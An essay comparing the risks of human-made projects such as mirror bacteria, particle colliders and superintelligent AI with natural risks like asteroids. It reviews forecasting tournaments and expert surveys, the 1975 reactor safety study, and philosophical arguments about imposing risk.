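Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, when *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing it was proving harder than one might think. The synthetic biologist John Glass had said that practically everyone agreed it was a bad idea. But scientists still had to decide which research to rule out, since mirror molecules may be useful and research on them could also bring a mirror cell closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would help in an outbreak but would not prevent one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by the research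 institute RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years and describes the policy discussion as still emerging.

With mirror bacteria, the answer could stop the project, and for now it has stopped the people who were closest to carrying it out. They asked the question early, before anyone had built an expensive machine, and they had no war to win. They could also keep working on mirror molecules, so they did not have to give up the whole field.

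### Experiments that nature has already run

The collider physicists had an advantage that the biologists lack. Cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years, so the physicists could check whether the Moon and the stars had survived them. For a collider to be dangerous, their theory of quarks or black holes would have to be wrong in a way that spared all those objects but still endangered the Earth.

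This works only if the natural events are similar enough to the experiment, there have been a great many of them, and a disaster would leave traces that somebody could observe. The bounds from the Moon range from excellent to worthless, depending on how closely the natural events must match the experiment. White dwarfs meet the last condition especially well, because if black holes had consumed them, we would still be here to notice that they were missing.

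Physicists also considered a third danger at RHIC. Empty space might be unstable, and a violent enough collision might start a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues cite a calculation that cosmic rays have produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Compared with RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, this puts the chance of RHIC triggering such a change at no more than about 2 in 10³⁶. But nobody would have survived such an event to record it, so this bound depends on how one accounts for observation selection effects.

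LA-602 relied on calculation rather than a natural trial. This was possible because the question, whether hot air gains energy faster than it loses it, was fairly simple. Enough was known about radiation to calculate the losses, and where the behavior of nitrogen was unknown, the paper could assume the worst and still reach a reassuring answer.

Mirror bacteria have had no such natural trial. We have never found any, but that is not evidence that they would be harmless. Evolution works by small changes, and an ordinary bacterium cannot turn into its mirror image one molecule at a time, because the mirror parts would not work with the rest of the cell. Ordinary bacteria are also a poor guide to the danger, since our immune systems evolved to deal with them.

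There has been no natural trial of superintelligence either. The closest thing is the appearance of human beings among less intelligent animals, which is a single case and harmed many of the other species. The Los Alamos physicists could calculate a worst case for nitrogen, but nobody knows how to set a comparable limit on what a superintelligence would want or be able to do.

Russell's imaginary physicists can point to old stars as evidence that their black holes are safe. A biologist or an AI developer who wants to give the same assurance has to rely on theory or on experiments with weaker or partial versions, or else not go ahead. This does not show that either project is more dangerous than a collider, because a risk can be tiny even if nobody can prove it.

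### Why four cases prove little

The bomb and both colliders left the world intact, but three harmless outcomes are very little evidence that fears about new technology are usually groundless. If each project had had a 50% chance of ending the world, all three would still have turned out well one time in eight. Under the one-in-ten standard, which rejects any level of risk that would have produced three harmless outcomes less than one time in ten, three successes rule out only risks above about 54% per project. The good reasons to think these projects were safe come from physical arguments about each one.

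The cases are also a selected sample. They became famous because someone thought of a dramatic way for the world to end and experts investigated it. Such a list could not include a project that had ended the world, and it leaves out accidents that nobody foresaw, such as the mousepox virus.

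## What forecasters say, and how far to trust the numbers

All overall estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence are people's judgements. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known ones in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. On these figures, unaligned AI is about a thousand times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as all natural causes combined, and about a hundred thousand times as likely as asteroids and comets.

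How long humans have survived limits how high the figure for natural catastrophes can be, but nothing similar limits the figure for AI. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that many people cite Ord's numbers even though they are one person's forecasts, and that Ord knows less about each danger than specialists do.

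### The tournament of 2022

Karger and his colleagues wanted to know whether other people would give similar numbers. From June to October 2022 they ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests to forecast short-term political and economic events.

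Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them.

It is hard to reward people for accurately predicting human extinction, because no one would survive to receive the reward. So for dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. They also paid cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

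Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median, or middle, forecast for each group. The tournament counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. The figures for natural catastrophes here exclude disease.

| Extinction by | Natural causes (superforecasters) | AI (superforecasters) | AI (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0004% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
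| 2050 | 0.0014% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.0043% | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from natural causes imply a steady risk of about 1 in 2 million a year, which is within all the bounds inferred from how long humans have survived. Their estimates for AI rise much faster. They thought AI was less likely than nature to wipe us out by 2030, but about 20 times more likely by 2050 and nearly 90 times more likely by 2100. The AI experts thought it was about 700 times more likely by 2100.

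Experts and superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure for natural risk by 2100. Karger had wondered whether experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. The two groups' agreement on natural risk suggests that this does not fully explain the experts' higher AI figures. It also shows that both groups will give very small probabilities when there are past events to count.

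The gap between AI and natural risks is smaller for disasters that fall short of extinction. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In a separate survey after the tournament, they gave natural diseases a 1% chance of doing so, and the median for other natural causes was 0.05%. By these estimates, AI was only about twice as dangerous as nature, and nuclear war, at 4%, was more dangerous than either. The forecasts therefore support the claim that AI is far more dangerous than nature only if the claim is about extinction.

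The organisers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything on these dangers, superforecasters put nuclear war first. This makes sense if they thought nuclear war was the bigger problem overall but AI was more neglected.

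#### How little the two groups converged

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of argument. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger warned that news during those months could also explain some of the change.

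Some of the discussions made no progress. Karger recalled that some experts based their forecasts on Ord's book, and that superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The experts' numbers are therefore not fully independent of Ord's, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems.

A follow-up project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger said the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged.

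The two groups agreed about more than you would guess from these numbers. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important intellectual work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause either extinction or the loss of at least half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. Ord's figure for natural risks would come to only about 0.1% over the same period. So even the sceptics thought an AI disaster far more likely than a remote possibility like a black hole near Earth. They mostly expected any disaster to come later.

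### How the wording changes the answer

A survey can reach many more people than a tournament, but respondents spend much less time on each question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 15% of those contacted took part.

Grace and colleagues gave researchers different versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances, 5% when it was about AI advances within the next 100 years, and 10% when it was about human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No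 researcher gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

The same thing happened with dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to justify.

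Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote *AI Risk Skepticism*, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey designed to explain such differences, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Their answers about extinction may therefore depend heavily on whatever the question brings to mind.

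Karger's team found that wording had a much larger effect on members of the public. Respondents first gave median probabilities of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The team then showed them a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes. Some people chose the lowest probability on the list, so the new figures may be no better than the old ones.

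After this enormous fall, AI accounted for about half of the total, compared with two fifths before, so its importance relative to other dangers hardly changed even though the absolute numbers were almost meaningless. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank the dangers, but less so for anyone comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers can count impacts, so the asteroid figure should stay the same however people phrase the question. If experts saw a similar list and lowered their 3% by a similar proportion, AI would rank far below natural catastrophes. In 2024 Karger said that his team had not yet tried this on the experts or superforecasters.

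### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers its regular panel gave in May and June 2026. The panel considered disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, rather than extinction, and made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

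| AI kills over a tenth of humanity by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' median forecast for such a disaster from any cause by 2100 was 15% if progress is rapid, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. The remaining third includes nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as nature, so these experts must think AI is more dangerous than nature in that scenario. If progress is slow, AI's share is only about 30%, so nature's share could be larger. That seems unlikely, though, because the superforecasters of 2022 attributed only about 12% of the total to nature, even including disease.

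The panel also expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some participants thought such events would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Russell expressed a similar hope when he told Pinker that he expected early warnings.

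### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or having a good record on similar questions. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

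Estimates of the risk from asteroids are well founded. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests and some physics help them estimate how large an impact would fill the sky with dust and make agriculture collapse. Combining the two estimates gives a probability of global catastrophe, and critics can check each step.

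Forecasters of AI risk have no small extinctions to extrapolate from and no theory that predicts what a superintelligence would do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons people gave in the tournament and found speculation that anybody might engage in, such as the suggestion that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The estimates varied accordingly, with a quarter of the AI experts putting the chance of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters putting it close to zero.

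Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Karger agrees that the participants were not a random sample, but thinks the bias among experts could go the other way, because the most worried might have been too busy working on the dangers to join a long tournament. He has some evidence of the bias Narayanan and Kapoor describe among superforecasters, three of whom told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong.

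A reader's comment below the essay raises a problem specific to deliberate projects. We can work out the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody does anything, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. With AI, doing nothing means there is no AI and so no danger. We could instead imagine developers who make AI more capable without making it safer, but companies improve its reliability anyway because customers want products that do as they ask. So it is unclear how much prevention is already reflected in a forecast of 3%, or how much difference more would make.

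The forecasts are still meaningful, because one can ask how likely a disaster is given everything people will probably do. But a 3% risk from AI would call for different decisions than a 3% risk from an asteroid. The asteroid figure could be the risk before anyone acts, whereas the AI figure is the risk forecasters expect to remain after a great deal of effort. Some of that effort might never happen if everyone found the figure reassuring.

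### What an unreliable number can still settle

A government that declines to give a probability still has to decide what to spend. If it spends money on tracking asteroids and nothing on AI safety, it is acting as if AI were less dangerous, or as if spending on AI safety would do no good. Karger makes a similar point about debates in which politicians assume that a danger is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. When they state a number, others can at least see where they disagree.

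Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely avoid such judgements themselves. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. This is a serious objection to banning a technology on the strength of a survey, but a much weaker objection to paying for safety research, which restricts nobody.

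Estimates that vary widely can also be good enough for a comparison. The next table shows several of the AI forecasts divided by the superforecasters' median forecast for natural extinction by 2100, which was 0.0043%.

| Forecast of catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Probability | Multiple of the natural figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 3% | 700 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 88 |
| AI expert a quarter of the way up from the lowest | 0.25% | 58 |
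| Sceptics in the follow-up project | 0.12% | 28 |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others' answers | 0.088% | 20 |
| Participant near the bottom of the whole tournament (5th percentile) | 0.00009% | 0.02 |

(The follow-up project asked about existential catastrophe, which is slightly broader than extinction.)

The median forecasts of both the experts and the superforecasters rate AI as more likely than nature to end humanity this century, so a reader who only wants to compare those two risks doesn't have to choose between the groups. A small minority disagree, including seven people in the tournament who put the chance of extinction by AI at exactly zero. Zero is difficult to defend for something that nobody has tried, although an estimate of one in a million is harder to refute.

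The ranking can be trusted only if the forecasters have not all made the same large mistake. The superforecasters' ranking would reverse if their AI figure were about 90 times too high, and seeing a list of unlikely events changed the public's answers by a factor of 600,000. So although the forecasts are decent evidence that informed people consider AI more dangerous than nature, they are weaker evidence that AI actually is more dangerous.

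Karger advises trying both 0.3% and 3% to see whether the decision changes. Either figure would justify more work on AI safety than on asteroids, if the work has a reasonable chance of helping. But the two figures might lead to different conclusions about whether to stop developing AI, because stopping would mean giving up large benefits. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that policymakers could also use methods that describe uncertainty without probabilities. These methods may better reflect how little anyone knows, but policymakers would still have to decide what to do.

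### How well people have predicted AI progress

We can check forecasts about AI's abilities much sooner than forecasts about extinction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

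Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have moved earlier. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That puts the even chance at least ten years earlier, although the newer question was easier because helping to solve a problem also counted.

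Not every forecast of AI progress has been too low. The Epoch AI article *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predicted scores on several standard tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. People also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain it.

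Todd's results are a reason to trust AI experts more than superforecasters about how fast AI will improve, and to think superintelligence more likely to arrive early than most people had assumed. That raises P(built), the chance that somebody builds it within a given period. A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Participants were asked to suppose that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to replace human labour completely, or something equally transformative. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. The experts' corresponding figures were 6% and 2%.

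Someone who now expects such AI well before 2070 should therefore pay more attention to the higher figures. But we can't tell from Todd's results whether 1% or 6% is closer to the truth, because that depends on what happens after people build it. Experts could be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether it will harm us. In the follow-up project, the answer to the best short-term question the two sides could find, due by 2030, was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between them.

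Ordinary scoring is also bad at catching people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. Suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then differ on only about 1% of events, and their scores on those events differ only slightly. If the lowest probability that the second forecaster will give is ε, the first has an average advantage of roughly ε² under a common scoring rule based on logarithms. Luck also affects the scores, and over *N* forecasts its effect on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The advantage shows only when 1/√N is smaller than ε², which gives:

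**N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million forecasts**

A quicker way to catch the second forecaster is to look only at the events given a 1% chance. If 500 of them each had a true chance of one in a million, the forecasts would lead us to expect about five to happen, and almost certainly none would. But this test only works for events we could survive and count, such as dam failures or bank collapses, and someone who judges those well might still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

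## Whether it is worse to create a risk than to leave a natural one

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether experimenters owe the rest of us a justification when their experiment is no more dangerous than an asteroid.

### The asteroid test

One possible justification is the asteroid test, the rule that a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Several people who helped make policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed this test during the argument over whether RHIC could destroy the Earth. Kent cites a Brookhaven memo of February 2000, whose recipients included the laboratory's director.

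Kent treats the test as a case of what he calls the argument of dominant risk. In its loose form, a new man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks we already face, which include nuclear war. A stricter form allows comparison only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid. Of these risks, large asteroid impacts seemed to be the greatest that anyone could estimate reasonably well.

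Kent's figures come from a 1994 estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 100 million years. Humans might survive such an impact, so he puts the extinction risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. The test uses the lower figure as its threshold. An experiment passes the ordinary version if its risk is below that threshold, while the cautious version requires the risk to be very small compared with it. With a population of six billion, a risk at the threshold means six expected deaths a year. The supernova bound on RHIC's risk, about 2 in a billion a year, would narrowly fail the ordinary version.

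Kent agrees with those who find the argument irrational, because an unavoidable risk does not justify an avoidable one. He points out that nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed another 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the danger. The asteroid risk is also not wholly unavoidable, since people can look for asteroids and may be able to deflect them. Still, Kent found that many thoughtful people accept some version of the argument, and he does not dismiss it outright. He concludes that nobody can legitimately use it to justify a risk of catastrophe unless there is something like a consensus in its favor.

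The test also gives odd results when our knowledge of asteroids changes. If astronomers search the sky and find nothing heading our way, the natural risk falls, and an experiment that used to pass may fail although nothing about it has changed. If they find an asteroid on a collision course, experiments that used to fail will pass. The test also applies to only one project at a time, so a hundred experiments could each pass and together be nearly a hundred times as dangerous as the asteroids.

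Defenders of the asteroid test have a reasonable point about consistency. If a society refuses to spend $100 million to remove a 1 in a billion risk from asteroids, it seems odd for that society to give up an experiment worth $200 million to avoid the same risk. But this argument depends on what the experiment is worth, which the asteroid test ignores. It also assumes the society is right to spend so little on asteroids.

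### Reactors and meteorites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, had already compared the danger from nuclear reactors with the danger from objects falling from the sky. It covered the 100 reactors that officials expected to be running by about 1980. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the three-year study, which cost about $4 million.

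No commercial American reactor had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk from past disasters. They worked out sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, such as a broken pipe followed by a breakdown of the emergency cooling, and estimated the probability of each step. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They expected most core melts to kill nobody. The summary compares the rare deadly accidents with other disasters in the United States.

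| Event | Yearly chance of 100 or more deaths | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The table that puts the risk from reactors level with the risk from meteorites counts only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary describes a reactor accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year. It would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, and even ten years at that rate would mean 1,700 cancers. For 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is about 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the chance of a meteorite killing a thousand people.

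The study offered its comparisons as perspective and left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide what risk was acceptable. The Commission went further, announcing in its press release that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), described the group's findings in a statement to Congress. The group praised the general method and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. But it thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that the summary gave too favourable an impression of reactors compared with other dangers. Lewis told the Commission that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe.

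The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still compare reactors with other dangers, but they had to state that the uncertainty was wide and that estimates far below what experience can confirm are hard to trust. The same warning applies to any comparison between the risk from an untried technology and the risk from an asteroid.

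*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply based on work by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Two months after the Commission's statement, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the accident revived the study's reputation, because the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with founding modern reactor risk analysis but calls its risk comparisons unsound.

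The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still compared new risks with existing ones in its 1986 safety goals, under which a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Based on the accident figures in the 1975 study, the added risk could be at most about 1 in 1.6 million a year. The rule resembles the cautious version of the asteroid test because the new risk must be very small compared with existing ones. But the regulator announced this limit publicly and applied it to an industry that supplies electricity, rather than looking for a reassuring comparison after someone had complained.

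### When a comparison can guide a decision

In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) names ten mistakes people make in debates about danger. One is the sheer size fallacy, which is to conclude that we should accept a risk because it is smaller than another we already accept. One of his examples, which the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013) reprinted in a blog post also titled *Fallacies of risk*, is the claim that we must accept a technology because it is less dangerous than a meteorite falling on our heads.

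Hansson objects to comparing a technology's risk with a meteorite's because nobody is choosing between the two. A comparison can directly guide a decision only if it is between options in that decision. Someone deciding whether to allow a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of farming that need none. Hansson adds that people usually accept risks together with benefits, and may reasonably refuse a smaller risk that brings them nothing.

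This rules out the asteroid test as a way to approve an experiment, but comparing risks is still useful. A government with a fixed budget for preventing disasters has to choose between telescopes and laboratory inspections, and it needs to know which would save more lives. Hansson also doesn't think that being natural makes a hazard acceptable, and his list includes a fallacy of naturalness.

### Why imposing a risk may be worse

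Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die. Philippa Foot illustrates this in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) with two rescues. In one, we hurry to save five people from the tide and so cannot help one person in danger elsewhere. In the other, we can reach the five only by driving over somebody trapped on the road. Either way five people live and one dies, but most of us think it would be wrong to drive over the trapped person. Foot argues that this is because we would be starting the sequence of events that kills someone, rather than allowing an existing one to continue. Experimenters who destroyed the world would have started the fatal sequence, whereas a government that failed to look for asteroids would have allowed one to continue.

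This distinction is harder to apply to risks than to certain deaths. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson discusses a question from Robert Nozick. If harming you violates your rights, how small a chance of harming you also violates them? If any chance does, nobody may drive through a town. A cut-off, such as one in a million, would allow driving, but Nozick saw that it fits badly with rights. People who believe in property rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they can't easily say that a right disappears when the probability of harm gets small.

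Consent might separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A mountaineer chooses to take the risk of climbing, whereas nobody asked the world's population about RHIC. But requiring everyone's actual consent would let each person veto everybody else's driving and heating, and Hansson thinks it would lead to "a society of stalemates". We could instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, but some people are more cautious than others, and Hansson knows of no proof that they would all agree on the same rule.

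Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose us to danger, then asks what conditions override it. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits outweigh it, because that would let some people endanger others for their own profit. He also rejects the rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it, because that would forbid a stranger's driving, which does me no good. He proposes instead that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, you and I may expose each other to the risks of driving because we both benefit from living in a society with cars.

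A collider might satisfy this rule even for somebody with no interest in quarks, if that person benefits from a world in which scientists are free to experiment. A risk of extinction would satisfy it less easily, because the system would have to give everyone on Earth a fair share of its benefits. An experiment that could kill everyone spreads the danger much more evenly than a factory that pollutes one neighbourhood, but its rewards may go mainly to the scientists, investors or country behind it. People in the future cannot consent, and if the experiment ends humanity they will never exist to benefit.

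Unlike an asteroid, a hazardous project also has people behind it who can stop it without inventing anything. This gives them a special responsibility, and sometimes makes the hazard much easier to remove. But stopping gives up everything the project would have achieved. That loss is small if an experiment would only satisfy a few people's curiosity, but many people could die if it would have cured a common disease.

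In an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson says that risks do not just exist, but that people take, run or impose them. He thinks this explains many quarrels between experts and the public. The experts discuss how large a risk is, while the public asks what right anyone has to impose it, so better estimates will not end such quarrels.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, so they consider a death caused by an experiment just as bad as one caused by an asteroid. They say our concern should depend on how likely each disaster is, how bad it would be and how much we can do about it.

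James Rachels argues in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones means to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and stands by while he drowns. Jones seems no better than Smith. The case is not decisive, since Jones's motives may be so bad that they hide a smaller difference between the two acts. But it undermines the idea that letting someone die is always a minor fault. A government that could easily deflect an asteroid and chose not to would be at fault in much the same way as Jones.

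Suppose a billion dollars could reduce the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids by 4 in a billion, or the risk from an experiment by 1 in a billion. With eight billion people alive, spending the money on asteroids would prevent 32 expected deaths a year, and spending it on the experiment would prevent 8. Someone who chose the second option because the experiment is man-made would accept 24 more expected deaths a year. Our instincts may push us towards this choice, since the participants in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line* preferred natural hazards to artificial ones that did the same harm.

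Consequentialists can still have reasons to be stricter with people who create risks than with people who leave natural ones in place. Letting one laboratory take a risk may encourage others to do the same, whereas tolerating the risk from one asteroid does not make other asteroids more likely to hit us. A rule that requires developers to prove their work safe also gives them a reason to make it safer. These are good reasons to regulate projects firmly, but they depend on the effects of the rules. If a strict rule drove a project to a country with no safety inspectors, a consequentialist would have to reconsider it.

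Hansson doubts that we should make such choices by multiplying probabilities by deaths. The usual defence of this method is that it works in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, they will save close to a hundred lives in most years, because chance evens out over many accidents. It can't even out for extinction, which can happen only once. Averages can also make a catastrophe look unimportant. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a calculation in which a meltdown that kills 50,000 people accounts for only about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents, because it is so improbable.

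This is a fair objection to relying on expected deaths alone, but it applies equally to asteroids and experiments. If we should be especially cautious about extinction, that is a reason to spend more on preventing both kinds of disaster, but not a reason to treat one as worse than the other.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify who is deciding. The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters most to the people running a risky experiment, because they would be doing the harm. It matters much less to a charity choosing whether to fund asteroid telescopes or laboratory safety. The charity will not have caused whatever danger remains, so it can think about rescue as a consequentialist would. A government is only a possible rescuer from asteroids, but it shares responsibility for the experiment's risk if it licenses or pays for the experiment.

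### Whether it matters how humanity ends

An event can be bad without anyone having done wrong. Philosophers who write about human extinction differ partly because some ask what would make it bad, and others ask what would make it wrong to cause.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He thinks the loss of the last 1% would matter far more than the loss of the other 99%, because most of human history may still lie ahead. Kent roughly estimates how many future lives could be at stake. If ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number of people alive at any one time. Kent says counting them would tighten his limit on acceptable risk from 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to 1 in 10²².

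Human extinction would destroy the same future whether an asteroid or a man-made disaster caused it. Counting future lives therefore makes both hazards ten million times more serious without changing which is worse. This is a strong argument for caring about extinction, but not for caring more about man-made extinction.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes the contractualist view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who will never exist cannot object to anything, so she counts only the pain, early death and distress of those who do exist. On this view, how humanity ends matters a great deal. A reckless experiment that killed everyone would wrong every person alive, but extinction might wrong no one if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result.

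In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers think everything bad or wrong about extinction lies in the process, while others think the absence of humans afterwards is a further loss. That absence would be the same after an asteroid as after an experiment, so anyone who thinks the cause matters has to find the difference in the process. But if the asteroid and the experiment each killed everyone instantly, neither would cause more suffering, and the only remaining difference would be that humans caused one of them.

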